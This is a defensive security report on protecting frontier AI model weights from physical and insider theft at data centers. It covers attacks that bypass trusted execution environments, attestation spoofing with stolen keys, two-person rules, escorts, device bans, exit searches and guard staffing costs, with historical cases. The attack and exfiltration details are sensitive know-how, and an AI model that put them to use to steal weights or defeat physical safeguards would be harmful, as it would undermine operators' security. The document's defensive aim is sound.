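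Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. NVIDIA had aimed to do more with its H100 AI chip. It wanted to prevent devices on the memory and data connections from leaking anything, and excluded only "sophisticated" physical attacks. But the H100's protected mode also depends on the server's main processor. Chuang and colleagues used keys stolen from an Intel processor to pass NVIDIA's check while running AI software without protection.

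These results don't show that a technician could steal a frontier model from a data center rack. The researchers attacked machines they controlled, and they targeted the main processor's memory rather than the AI chip's own. At a data center, an intruder would have to open a server and normally shut it down to insert the board. After a case alarm or an unexplained outage, staff should therefore inspect the machine before it handles weights again.

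A company that rents computing power may want protected computing because it doesn't fully trust the data center operator's technicians, but the chip makers assume that the operator keeps attackers away from the machines. Although protected computing can stop a remote intruder or a curious administrator, it can't replace cages, rack locks or guards.

### Proving where a machine is

An attacker could also avoid the data center's locks by extracting keys from a processor somewhere else and using them to impersonate a protected machine, so that an AI company sends it the weights. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) points out that an attestation certifies what code is running but not where.

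One remedy is for the data center operator to sign a certificate for each processor it owns. The AI company then sends secrets only to processors with a certificate. Sakurai's version adds about 5 milliseconds to the usual check and lets the operator cancel a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. Intel has proposed a similar system for its own processors.

The certificate is only as reliable as the operator's control of the building. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest operator could move a listed machine to another location, where it would keep passing the check until the certificate expired or someone updated the inventory. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can reach the operator's own machines. Operators can reduce this risk by canceling a certificate whenever a machine leaves its rack and issuing a new one only after someone other than the technician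 who moved the machine confirms its location.

A more lasting solution would be hardware designed to resist an attacker with physical access to it. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and perform all computations on them internally. It would accept only a small set of commands and run no general-purpose software. Thiergart and colleagues warn that new security features in AI chips take years to develop, so companies have to raise such requirements with chip makers while a chip is still being designed.

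## Requiring two people for access

A lock on a rack keeps out unauthorized people, but it doesn't stop a technician who is allowed to open the rack from stealing a working drive instead of replacing a failed one. The two-person rule addresses this by never leaving anyone alone with the equipment. Both people must be authorized, know the work well enough to recognize a wrong act, and be able to see what the other is doing. A dishonest technician then has to recruit the second person, deceive them, or wait until they look away.

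### What counts as two people

The two-person rule is best known from US nuclear weapons. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) calls an area where the rule applies a "no-lone zone". Everyone on a team must have passed a personnel reliability program, completed safety training and been assigned to the task. They must also be able to detect a wrong act promptly. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* similarly requires each person to have technical knowledge and to be positioned where they can detect a wrong operation.

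Under the Air Force rule, a violation occurs as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper, even if they touch nothing. Partners may briefly lose sight of each other if constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible.

Two-person rules exclude some pairs. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and a guard who controls the entrance can't be the second person for someone inside. The Department of Defense also bars people with "Sigma 14" access from teams that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 covers information about how someone might bypass a weapon's protections. An AI company could similarly keep the engineers who designed its tamper alarms off its repair teams.

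A single escort is a weaker safeguard than two qualified people, because a visitor usually can't tell whether the escort is doing something wrong. The Air Force therefore requires a two-person team to escort anyone who isn't qualified.

Dual authorization, in which two people approve an action on a screen, can stop a lone administrator from copying the model weights with a command, but not from pulling a drive out of a rack. A second person in the data hall might stop the theft of the drive but wouldn't see a command typed in another building. Thiergart and colleagues require both measures in their SL5 draft, and any dual authorization for operations on the weights must include at least one person with the highest clearance.

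### Keys that no one person can use

An operator can enforce the two-person rule mathematically for cryptographic keys. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three employees should be able to recover it. The operator picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line y = 7 + 5x. Each employee receives one point on the line. The heights at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 12, 17 and 22. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, which is the line's height at x = 0. With only one point, an employee could draw a line through any possible key. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key. They can require three people by using a parabola instead of a line.

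The best-known public example protects the internet's root zone, the top level of the system that translates domain names into network addresses. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates that system, keeps the main signing key in tamper-resistant devices at two US sites and holds a ceremony to use it about four times a year. The devices are in one safe and the smart cards that activate them are in another, and a different employee opens each safe. Each site has seven volunteers from outside ICANN, who each hold the key to a deposit box containing a card. At least three must attend the ceremony. An administrator follows a published script while a witness records every step, and ICANN streams the ceremony online.

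The ceremony needs only three of the seven volunteers, so it can go ahead if a few are ill or stuck at an airport. Even so, ICANN had to postpone the February 2020 ceremony when a safe wouldn't open. An AI company could use a similar ceremony to create or restore the key that encrypts its stored weights, but not for routine repairs, which happen too often.

### How doors enforce the rule

A door controller can require two different people to badge in within a set time, such as 30 seconds, before it opens an empty room. Once two people are inside, a third can enter alone. When only two remain, they have to badge out together. Fire safety rules generally prevent the system from locking anyone in, so it sounds an alarm if one of them leaves alone.

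Two badges don't prove that two people are present, since one technician could use a colleague's card. A biometric check of each person prevents this. The operator can also put a small waiting room between the mantrap and the data hall, with an inner door that opens only when both partners have arrived, so that the first person through the mantrap doesn't enter the hall alone.

Requiring two people to enter together doesn't ensure that they watch each other once inside. In a large hall, two technicians could work at opposite ends all day and still meet the requirement. The access rule in the SL5 draft has the same weakness, since it requires two authorized people to be present but doesn't require them to stay in sight of each other. An operator could address this by assigning each pair to a single rack and using rack locks that need both badges.

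According to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, the two launch keys at US missile silos are too far apart for one person to turn both within the short time allowed, so launching requires two people.

### How RAND's rule differs from the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft requires two people in a Red Zone at all times. This is meant to stop someone acting alone, but two corrupt technicians with the right clearance could satisfy it. RAND's SL4 rule requires further approval even for a pair, so the two would have to persuade or deceive a third person. However, approval to enter doesn't keep them together once they are inside. RAND's SL5 requires that approval and also bans being alone with the system.

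An operator can combine two-person access with a supervisor's approval fairly cheaply. A supervisor who can't enter the hall could check each visit against a repair order and then release the door for a named pair. The supervisor should be able to see the fault report without relying on the pair, who could otherwise invent a fault.

### Sabotage at Doel 4

On August 5, 2014, someone opened a valve by hand at Doel 4, a Belgian nuclear reactor, and drained the oil that lubricated its steam turbine. The saboteur also turned the valve's indicator so that it still showed "closed". About 65,000 liters of oil escaped in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The reactor shut down automatically. The turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, but the repairs and lost production cost almost 140 million euros, the broadcaster BRF reported ten years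 later.

Within a week, regulators thought that a worker had probably done it deliberately, according to World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014). Investigators never found out who did it. BRF says that the plant hadn't consistently tailored badge permissions to individual employees and had too few cameras in the area, which left too many possible suspects. The authorities closed the case in 2022.

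Belgium's nuclear regulator responded with a "four eyes" rule, more cameras and a new badge system. *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*, in The Brussels Times, says the rule allowed employees to enter certain areas only in pairs. In the Belgian parliamentary report *Stand van zaken van de veiligheid van de Belgische kerncentrales* (Dierick, 2015), the regulator's head describes it as a double visual check of all operations. The second version is stricter because it covers employees' work as well as their access.

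A partner would probably have noticed someone opening the valve. Even if both people had been involved, door records showing who entered together would have given investigators a much shorter list of suspects. A data center's cooling plant has similar valves, so an operator that fears sabotage should consider requiring two people for access there as well as to the servers.

### The NSA after Snowden

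Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from its systems. The NSA responded with 40 security measures, including two-person access to its data centers and machine rooms. Its director wanted them all finished by June 2015.

In August 2016, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General reported on seven of the measures and found that the NSA had only partly put two-person access in place. Auditors saw unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment at three of the four sites they visited, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) also reported the unsecured racks.

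Unlocked racks weaken the two-person rule because a pair with a good reason to be in the room can reach every machine in it. The door log records that two people entered, but not which racks they opened.

The auditors also found that the NSA hadn't reduced the number of people with privileged computer access or the number allowed to move data on removable media, although it had reported both measures as complete. Requiring two people at the machine room door does little to stop an administrator who can copy files from a desk. The NSA argued that it had made extensive progress in a short time and that no single measure could remove the threat, which is fair. But if an intelligence agency hadn't fully applied the two-person rule three years after a major leak, an AI company shouldn't expect to introduce it in a few weeks.

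### What the rule costs

The cost of requiring two people depends mainly on how often people have to touch the machines. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing. About 78% of them, or about six a day, had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 37 such interruptions a day.

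If each fault needed a one-hour visit, sending a second person would add 37 person-hours a day, or about 13,500 a year. At 1,800 working hours a year per employee, that would take seven or eight more employees.

This is too low if repairs have to start right away, because faults don't arrive at regular intervals. On average, 1.5 visits would be underway at any time, but if faults occurred at random, more than three would be underway about 7% of the time. An operator that accepted an occasional wait could keep three pairs on duty around the clock. The second person in each pair would add a post staffed 8,760 hours a year, so the three extra posts would need about 15 employees. At an assumed $200,000 each, those employees would cost $3 million a year.

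Staffing for two-person access is a small expense for a site whose chips may have cost billions of dollars. Finding the people may be harder. Under the SL5 draft, each person needs the highest clearance, which involves interviewing the candidate and their references and repeating the screening every 13 months. The second person also has to understand the repair. A guard could do the job for less money but might not be able to tell a normal replacement cable from one with a recording device inside.

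The Llama 3 figures come from 2024 hardware and include only faults that interrupted training. Broken fans, failed storage drives and routine maintenance would add visits. An operator should use its own repair records instead, and the extra person-hours will change in proportion to the number of visits.

### When both people fail

The rule also nearly doubles the number of people with access. In the example above, 15 technicians working alone become about 29 working in pairs. If each has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt rises from 14% to 25%. But a theft now usually requires two corrupt technicians, and the chance that at least two of the 29 are corrupt is about 3.4%. The rule therefore still reduces the risk by about three-quarters, provided that honest technicians notice what their partners are doing.

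The assumption that two people act independently is optimistic, because colleagues may share a grievance and a corrupt technician can recruit a friend. In 2014, the US Air Force found that 92 of roughly 190 missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. All of them had passed the personnel reliability program. Cheating on a test is far less serious than stealing a weapon, but the case shows that a group can come to tolerate a violation.

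Rotating partners makes such an understanding harder to build. The NIST control behind the draft's dual authorization rule recommends rotation for this reason. But if a foreign state has already recruited two technicians, they can wait, because random rotation will eventually pair them. Announcing the pairs only at the start of a shift makes it harder for them to plan for a particular day. Drawing each partner from a different team also helps, especially if the teams have different managers.

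Even an honest partner may stop paying attention after watching hundreds of legitimate repairs, and approve whatever the other person does. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber. Several people in turn skipped the checks that would have revealed the warheads, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours. The Associated Press reported in 2013 that missile launch crews had twice that year left a blast door open while one of the two officers slept. The rules allowed one officer to sleep only if the door was closed.

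Giving the second person something to do keeps them attentive. They could read the serial number of each part aloud, compare it with the repair order, and hold the removed drive until staff destroy it. Supervisors could occasionally ask a technician to reach for the wrong machine and see whether the partner objects.

The Air Force also uses seals that show whether anyone has opened protected equipment. Only two-person teams may install the seals, and the installers may not look after the unused stock. A data center could seal its server cases the same way, so that the next team would notice any unrecorded opening. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) describes further protections for the weapons themselves, such as coded locks and separate storage of critical parts, which still work if both people on a team are corrupt. Storing encryption keys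 away from the drives gives a data center similar protection.

### Sending fewer people in

The simplest way to reduce the cost of the rule is to delay repairs. If each of the 37 daily faults disabled a server with eight GPUs, and each repair was delayed by an extra half day, about 150 more of the 100,000 GPUs would be idle at any time. With that many spares, the operator could do all repairs during a day shift, when supervisors are present, and wouldn't need pairs on standby at night. The number of extra staff would fall back toward seven or eight.

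Software can already handle much of the immediate work. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in those 54 days, because automated systems dealt with the other interruptions. A technician eventually has to replace a broken part, but restarting a machine or moving its work to another machine doesn't require a visit.

Robots that swap drives, cables or whole servers could eliminate more staff visits. Bribery is less of a risk with a robot than with a technician, but whoever controls the robot can handle hardware inside the data hall, possibly from another continent. Two people should therefore have to approve its commands, and its network should have no outside connection. It should also put removed parts in a locked container that only two people together can open. Robots will break down, so the site still needs a few pairs of people who can go in and repair them.

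## Controlling visitors, contractors and what people carry

Even a site with enough trusted technicians to work in pairs has to let outsiders in. Suppliers send engineers to fix their own equipment, inspectors check the fire systems, and customers ask to see their machines. The operator usually knows much less about these people than about its own staff, so it has to limit where they go and what they carry, and decide who watches them. It also has to limit what employees carry, because a technician can walk out with a memory card as easily as a visitor can.

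### A visit from request to exit

Microsoft publishes a fairly complete account of how it handles visitors to its data centers. The visitor signs a nondisclosure agreement, and the data center's managers review and approve the visit in advance. A ticketing system stores the request, so investigators can later see who approved it. When the visitor arrives, staff check a government ID or a Microsoft badge.

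The visitor then gets a sticky badge marked "Escort Only", which opens no doors. The escort, a full-time employee or someone else the managers have approved, must stay with the visitor throughout. A supervisor in the control room also follows the visit on camera and through the alarm system. The visitor goes through metal detection screening at the exit from the server floor, then hands in the badge at the last checkpoint. A badge that a visitor takes home expires within 24 hours.

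Guards count the temporary badges at the start and end of every shift. They keep metal keys in an electronic cabinet that a guard opens with a badge and a PIN, and nobody may take a key off the site. If someone loses a key, Microsoft may have to change as few as one rack lock or as many as every lock in the building. Lending a contractor a badge is safer than lending a key because staff can cancel a badge from the control room.

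The visit request should list the machine, the task, the tools and any replacement parts, so that guards at the exit can compare what the visitor is carrying with what they brought in. The visit log should also record the escort's name, the racks the visitor opened and the parts they replaced. A log with only names and times doesn't allow the exit check, and it doesn't help much if someone finds a strange device in a rack three months later.

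The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is stricter about who can be an escort, requiring someone with the highest clearance in a Red Zone. Even employees one level below need such an escort, and the site has to log everything that escorted people do there.

### Escorts who don't understand the work

An escort who doesn't understand the work can keep a visitor from wandering off, but can't tell whether the visitor is doing something harmful at the machine they came to work on. If an engineer connects a laptop to a pump controller, an escort from the front desk won't know whether the engineer is reading a fault code or changing the pump's settings.

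Microsoft says the escort reviews what the visitor does, but doesn't say what the escort must know about the work. The SL5 draft's clearance requirement doesn't ensure that knowledge either, because a clearance is evidence that someone is trustworthy, not that they understand equipment such as pumps.

The operator could assign an escort who shares the visitor's trade for any work on servers, network equipment or control systems, and a guard for simpler jobs, such as painting. The escort should read the work order beforehand and stop the job if the visitor departs from it. For the most sensitive machines, one of the site's own technicians could do the work while the visiting engineer gives instructions. This takes longer, but the visitor never has to touch the machine or connect a laptop to it.

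### How many escorts a site needs

If 300 contractors come to a site each day and one escort can watch three of them, escorting them all would take 100 escorts. The site might need 200 if all the work were in Red Zones, where the SL5 draft also requires two authorized people to be present at all times. At the $200,000 per employee assumed for the pairs of technicians, 200 escorts would cost $40 million a year, not counting cover for breaks or a second shift.

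If only 60 of the 300 contractors need to enter a Red Zone, they form 20 groups, and the site needs at most 40 escorts, which cost $8 million. Keeping pumps and electrical equipment out of the Red Zone can therefore save a lot of money on escorts.

Groups of three also work only if the contractors stay together. If they are working at different racks, the escort can watch only one of them properly.

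For a contractor who comes every day for six months, vetting may be cheaper than escorting. Federal regulations (eCFR) require US nuclear plants to monitor the "initial and continuing trustworthiness and reliability" of people with unescorted access. A data center could vet its regular contractors and let them work unescorted in certain rooms. These contractors would then be insiders, so the operator would have to watch for the same warning signs in them as in its own employees.

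Hundreds of contractors may work in a hall during construction, before it contains any model weights. Escorting them all would be expensive, and they could steal only equipment at that stage, but someone could hide a device in a wall or cable tray and use it after the hall opens. The operator should search the finished hall thoroughly, then change the locks and access lists before the weights arrive.

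### The Sumitomo Mitsui case

The best-known attack attributed to false janitors, at Sumitomo Bank's London offices, probably didn't involve any janitors. After the trial in 2009, the detective who led the investigation said that the bank's own security supervisor, Kevin O'Donoghue, had let two hackers in. *Mission Impossible at the Sumitomo Bank* (Warren and Streeter, 2005) had reported that investigators suspected cleaning staff of attaching recording devices to keyboards, and RAND later described the culprits as attackers posing as overnight janitors.

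In September 2004, the hackers went to the reception desk and one of them asked for O'Donoghue, according to Ando in *The big heist that came so close*. O'Donoghue took them upstairs. When other workers challenged him about the men, he said they were there for a card game, according to The Register's *How police busted UK's biggest cybercrime case* (2009). SecurityInfoWatch's *Inside the workings of a failed high-tech bank heist* adds that he used other employees' security cards.

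The hackers installed commercial software that recorded what employees typed. iTnews' *Foiling a thoroughly modern bank heist* explains that the software stored the passwords on the computers instead of sending them over the internet, so the bank's network defenses didn't detect it. A few weeks later, the hackers came back for the passwords and tried to transfer £229 million to accounts abroad. They made a mistake in the transfer instructions, and no money left the bank.

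O'Donoghue had turned down the sensitivity of the motion sensors that started the bank's cameras, but he missed two or three of them, and the cameras they controlled recorded him with the hackers. A court sentenced him to four years and four months in prison.

Requiring visitors to have an escort would not have stopped this attack, because the hackers had one. The bank's mistake was letting one person receive visitors, escort them and change the camera settings. At a data center, the person who approves a visit should not be the escort, and neither should be able to issue badges or adjust cameras. Microsoft's management approval and control room monitoring provide some of this separation.

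The bank's employees challenged the two men and wondered why O'Donoghue was asking about extra access badges. Staff need a way to report such concerns outside the security team, because the natural person to tell at the bank was O'Donoghue himself.

The bank later linked its door system to its computer logins and required fingerprints and one-time passwords, according to iTnews. A linked system can raise an alarm when someone logs in at an office desk but the account's owner has not entered the building.

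### Phones, glasses, tools and medical devices

A visitor under constant escort can still bring in something harmful. Almost any modern personal device can record or store data, and many can also transmit it.

| Item | What it could do near the machines | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Phone or laptop | Copy data, photograph screens, record conversations | Leave it in a locker; provide a landline for emergencies |
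| Camera or smart glasses | Photograph screens, locks and the layout of the hall | Use a site-owned camera; bring ordinary prescription glasses |
| Smartwatch | Record sound, store files, transmit by radio | Leave it in a locker |
| Memory card, USB stick or drive | Take data out or bring malicious software in | Use only numbered, site-owned media, and return them at the exit |
| Tools and test equipment | Contain storage or a radio that guards don't recognize | Keep duplicates on site; otherwise list each item on entry and exit |
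| Hearing aid, insulin pump or pacemaker | Transmit by radio or store data, depending on the model | Review the model before the visit, and never separate people from devices they need |

One photograph could capture a research idea or an encryption key, which may be only 64 characters long. Nobody could steal model weights this way, because they are terabytes of numbers, too many to photograph off a screen.

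Smart glasses are hard to police because they can look like ordinary glasses. Guards could ask people who need prescription lenses to wear a plain pair, but they would first have to recognize the smart ones. RAND warns more generally that it may become harder over time to make sure people aren't carrying any digital technology.

Medical devices need a different approach because their owners may not be able to leave them behind. A site could ask for the device model in advance, find out whether its radio can be turned off safely, and record the approval so that guards don't question the wearer every morning. If the device isn't acceptable near the weights, the company could offer the employee similar work elsewhere. The reviewer should need to know only what the device can do, not the employee's diagnosis.

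### Three policies on devices

| Policy | What people may bring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approved devices only, as at Microsoft | Devices the operator has approved for the server floor | Guards have to control how people use the devices inside |
| No digital devices, as in RAND's SL4 | No laptops, phones or USB sticks in or near the protected area | Guards still have to find small items that people hide or forget |
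| SCIF practice | Personal electronics usually stay in lockers outside; officials can approve exceptions, including medical devices | Each exception needs a review, and detectors that look for radio signals miss devices that don't transmit |

Microsoft allows visitors to have personal phones and laptops in its server rooms, but only for emergency calls and taking notes, according to its page on equipment management. Visitors may not take photos or plug a phone into a machine.

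These rules depend heavily on the escort, who has to tell whether a visitor is typing a note or taking a picture. They also make the metal detector at the exit less useful, because when a visitor is allowed to carry a phone, the guard already knows why the alarm went off and can't see what is stored on the phone.

RAND's ban is easier to enforce because any phone a guard finds is a violation. Under SL4, guests may never bring phones near the sensitive network, and only employees can get exceptions. This is reasonable because a guest can usually manage without a phone for an hour, while an employee may have to go without one every day for years.

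SCIFs add lockers, which make the rule easier to follow, and sometimes detectors that pick up a phone's radio signals. These detectors are good at finding a phone someone forgot in a jacket, but they can't find a memory card because it doesn't transmit.

A site could use more than one of these policies. For example, it could allow phones in offices without access to the protected network, restrict them in ordinary server rooms and ban all personal electronics from the rooms where machines hold model weights.

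### A model on a memory card

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 4 bits, takes up 500 gigabytes:

1,000,000,000,000 × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 500,000,000,000 bytes

A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a 500-gigabyte model. At 100 megabytes per second, copying the model to the card would take about 83 minutes.

A company may store its weights at more than 4 bits each, but RAND advises it to assume 4 when setting limits on copying, because a model compressed to that size could still work well. A thief might also get dangerous capabilities from only part of a model, so RAND recommends assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. In this example, that is 50 gigabytes, which takes about 8 minutes to copy.

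The exit search shouldn't be the only protection against this kind of theft. Disabled ports and encrypted storage can keep a thief from getting a usable copy.

Limits on copying protect the weights from people who have permission to use them. RAND gives 400 kilobytes per hour as an example limit for one type of restricted connection at SL3. At that rate, copying 500 gigabytes would take about 143 years, and 50 gigabytes about 14 years.

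RAND's SL5 rules also limit the data leaving the isolated network to 50 gigabytes a month, counting network connections, drives and paper together. At that rate, stealing 500 gigabytes of weights would take ten months, but a thief who needed only 50 gigabytes could finish in one. An operator should therefore base the monthly limit on the size of its own model. RAND also wants each approved disc or drive to hold no more than a hundredth of the weights, which would be 5 gigabytes for a 500-gigabyte model.

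If these measures fail, guards may still find the memory card at the exit. However, a walk-through metal detector set to find weapons may not react to something with less metal than a house key. At a more sensitive setting, it would also react to zippers, belts and shoes. The operator could reduce these alarms by having people change into site-owned work clothes without pockets or metal parts. Guards could then use a sensitive setting and investigate every alarm. They should test the detector with real memory cards, because detecting a test weapon is weak evidence that it will detect a card.

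Storage media also leave the building legitimately when drives fail. Microsoft has two employees supervise any storage media outside the secure area, and authorized staff stay with the media until its destruction. For shipments, the company uses sealed containers and has the recipient check the contents against an inventory. It requires some equipment to be destroyed on site.

### How often guards miss things

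The best recent evidence on searches comes from US federal buildings, where about 13,000 contract guards screen visitors. *Federal Protective Service* (2025) describes 27 attempts by investigators from Congress's Government Accountability Office to bring in a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife. Guards missed the item in 13 of the 27 attempts. The investigators went to 14 buildings, 11 of them in the two highest risk categories.

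The agency that oversees the guards had similar results in its own tests. GAO analyzed 488 of those tests from fiscal years 2020 through 2023 and found that guards missed the item in about half. In tests reported in 2010, guards missed it in 35 of 53. The newer results are better, but the tests may have differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that the guards improved.

The agency learned little from these failures. It gave "human factor" as the reason in more than 80% of the cases, although some of the written descriptions mentioned faulty equipment, which more training wouldn't fix, or guards who hadn't done a second search properly. A data center should record what the guard saw, what the equipment showed and which step went wrong, then fix the problem and repeat the test.

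These figures don't predict how well guards would do at a data center. GAO didn't choose the buildings to represent all federal buildings, and guards at a public office screen far more strangers than guards at a server room. But a memory card is much smaller than a baton, and so likely harder to find. Without test results of its own, an operator has no good reason to assume that its guards find nearly everything.

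A search that misses half of all items can still deter people who would have to smuggle things out repeatedly. Suppose guards search one person in 20 at random and find a hidden item half the time. A smuggler then has a 2.5% chance of getting caught on each trip, and about a 72% chance of getting caught at least once over 50 trips. But a thief with the whole model on one card needs only one trip, and would get past the guards 97.5% of the time. Operators should therefore search everyone who leaves the area near the weights.

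### Harold Martin and Jack Teixeira

Even random searches may fail to stop someone who removes secrets for years. Harold Martin, a contractor who worked for the NSA and other agencies, took classified material home from the late 1990s until his arrest in August 2016. Prosecutors said investigators seized about 50 terabytes of digital data and thousands of pages of documents. Not all of the data was classified, but 50 terabytes would hold 100 copies of the model in the memory card example. A court sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2019.

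Martin had the clearances his work required, so an escort rule wouldn't have applied to him. Public records don't fully show how he got so much material out, so it is hard to say which search should have caught him.

Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, a job much like that of a data center technician. In 2022 and 2023, he shared classified information on the chat service Discord, first by typing it out and later by posting photos of printed documents he had taken home. In 2024, a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

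A ban on phones wouldn't have stopped Teixeira from taking the photos, because he took them at home, and metal detectors don't detect paper. An Air Force investigation found that members of his unit had seen him taking notes on classified material, and that some failed to report what they knew to the proper security officials. People on the night shift could spend hours alone, and nobody controlled what they printed.

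A thief couldn't steal a 500-gigabyte model on paper, since printing it would take more than 100 million pages, but a single page could hold an encryption key or the main idea behind a new training method. Guards should therefore check papers as well as electronics at the exits from rooms with such information, and the operator should limit and record printing. In mid-2023, after Teixeira's arrest, the Defense Department told its organizations to plan for electronic device detectors in their SCIFs. These may help catch someone who brings in a phone, but they wouldn't have detected Teixeira's printouts.

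### The cost to staff and repairs

Searches and device bans take up workers' time. If 600 workers each leave a protected area three times a day and every search takes two minutes, searches take 60 hours a day. If only 40 server technicians need to enter the area, they take 4 hours. It is therefore usually better to save time by keeping the protected area small than by searching people less thoroughly.

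RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures they expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture, and their estimates of both costs and benefits varied widely. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) calls for "proportionate security friction", meaning no more inconvenience than is needed to reduce the risk. If two measures give equal protection at the same total cost, it recommends the one that disrupts operations less.

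Operators should look for ways to make strict rules easier to live with. A phone ban is more tolerable if families can reach employees through a staffed desk that passes on urgent messages right away. Suppliers' engineers need diagnostic software, so the site could keep its own laptops with that software installed. Searches should also apply to executives.

When a single eight-GPU server is down, waiting half an hour for an escort loses only 4 GPU-hours. If a cooling fault shuts down a hall with 20,000 GPUs, the same wait loses 10,000. The operator should keep qualified escorts on call for faults like that, so that nobody has to choose between following the escort rule and getting the hall running again quickly.

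## Guard forces and armed response

Searches, escorts and alarms all depend on guards, and guard forces differ widely in what they can do about an intruder. A contract guard at a commercial data center mostly watches, writes reports and calls the police. Guards at a US nuclear power plant carry rifles and must be able to fight off a team of attackers. The Department of Energy (DOE), which makes and stores parts for nuclear weapons, has protective forces that resemble small military units. RAND's SL5 calls for several armed guards at all times, so an AI company aiming for SL5 has to decide how closely to copy the nuclear sites.

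### Commercial, nuclear plant and DOE guards

The nuclear plant column below describes the federal rules that applied in 2025. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since begun revising how it oversees security.

| | Commercial data center | Nuclear power plant | DOE protective force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Depends on the state and the contract; usually a criminal record check | Criminal, job and credit history, psychological assessment, drug and alcohol tests, continuing observation | Federal security clearance; regular medical and psychological reviews for the most sensitive posts |
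| Training | Depends on the state and the contract; California requires 40 hours, some states none | Yearly weapons test, quarterly tactical drills, yearly mock attack | Weapons and fitness tests, mock attacks |
| Weapons | Usually none | Handguns, shotguns and rifles; the NRC can authorize machine guns | Includes automatic weapons and armored vehicles |
| Power to use force | Much the same as any private citizen's | Mainly self-defense and defense of others, under state law | Federal power to arrest; may use deadly force to prevent the theft of a nuclear weapon |
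| Attack they must defeat | None set by law | Sabotage by a trained, armed team, possibly with an insider's help | Theft or sabotage; details classified |

Commercial guarding is a broad service. For example, Allied Universal, a large security company, offers access control, visitor management, video monitoring and cleaning in its *Data Center Security & Facility Services*. A customer that buys both guards and cleaners from one supplier should have different managers vet and supervise the two groups, because either could let an intruder in.

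The last row of the table is what the nuclear industry calls the design basis threat. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* defines it as the characteristics, equipment, methods and tactics of the attackers a site must be able to defend against. The public version describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die and may have automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles. The government keeps the number of attackers secret. Federal rules do not require nuclear plants to defend against an attack by a foreign government.

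AI data centers have no equivalent. RAND's levels describe how capable an attacker is, but they don't specify how many armed people the guards must be able to stop. Without deciding that, an operator can't tell whether it has hired enough armed guards. It could, for example, plan for four robbers with handguns and power tools, and choose the walls, the weapons and the number of guards on that basis.

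Guards' legal authority to use force matters as much as their weapons. If a technician runs for the gate with a stolen drive, a private guard in most states may use reasonable force to detain the technician, but may not shoot just to recover the drive. A DOE guard could shoot to stop the theft of a nuclear weapon. No law gives model weights similar protection, so arming private guards helps mainly against attackers who threaten people's lives.

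### Staffing a post around the clock

A guard post staffed around the clock needs 168 hours of coverage a week, or 4.2 full-time guards working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave and training. If leave and training reduce each guard's availability to 1,800 hours a year, the post needs about 4.9 guards (8,760 ÷ 1,800).

The number of guards needed to staff a post around the clock is easy to underestimate. Whitehead and colleagues calculated that a nuclear plant could save $210 million over 40 years with ten fewer guards per shift. Their figures implied three guards per post, which wouldn't cover weekends. With 4.2 guards per post, the savings would be $294 million.

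Many sites use 12-hour shifts. Four guards can cover one post around the clock by averaging 42 hours a week each, but every vacation or sick day means overtime for someone else. If one of the four quits, the other three have to average 56 hours a week until a replacement arrives, even if none of them takes a day off.

Ghost Robotics says a guard can cost about $150,000 a year, according to The New American's *Robot Dogs Being Deployed at Data Centers as Public Opposition Grows*, but the company sells robot dogs for patrols and has an interest in a high figure. At that price, one post would cost about $730,000 a year, while the company's robot starts at around $165,000. A robot can take over some patrols and send back video, but a person still has to respond to what it finds.

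### Why armed response costs so much more

An unarmed site needs enough guards to staff its gates, patrols and control room. A site with an armed response force also needs people who are free to leave what they are doing and fight, and they spend nearly all their time waiting.

Under the 2025 rules, a nuclear plant had to keep at least ten armed responders available at all times. If each guard spent another 150 hours a year in training, each position would need 5.3 guards, so ten positions would need 53. At $150,000 each, the 53 guards would cost about $8 million a year, and armed guards usually cost more than unarmed ones. The operator would also have to pay for instructors, a firing range, secure weapons storage and insurance.

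That is a lot for an ordinary data center but not for a leading AI company. The Security Industry Association says that physical protection often gets 5% or less of a data center's construction budget, and sometimes less than 1% at major companies. On a $10 billion campus, 1% is $100 million, enough to pay those 53 guards for more than 12 years.

Weapons also add danger. A guard may fire by accident or mistake a contractor with a tool for an attacker. Someone may steal a gun, and a guard who turns against the site is already armed. During an alarm, armed guards and police officers who have never met could shoot at each other. Joint drills, distinctive clothing and a shared radio channel reduce that last risk, but they require the police to take part.

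### What mock attacks show

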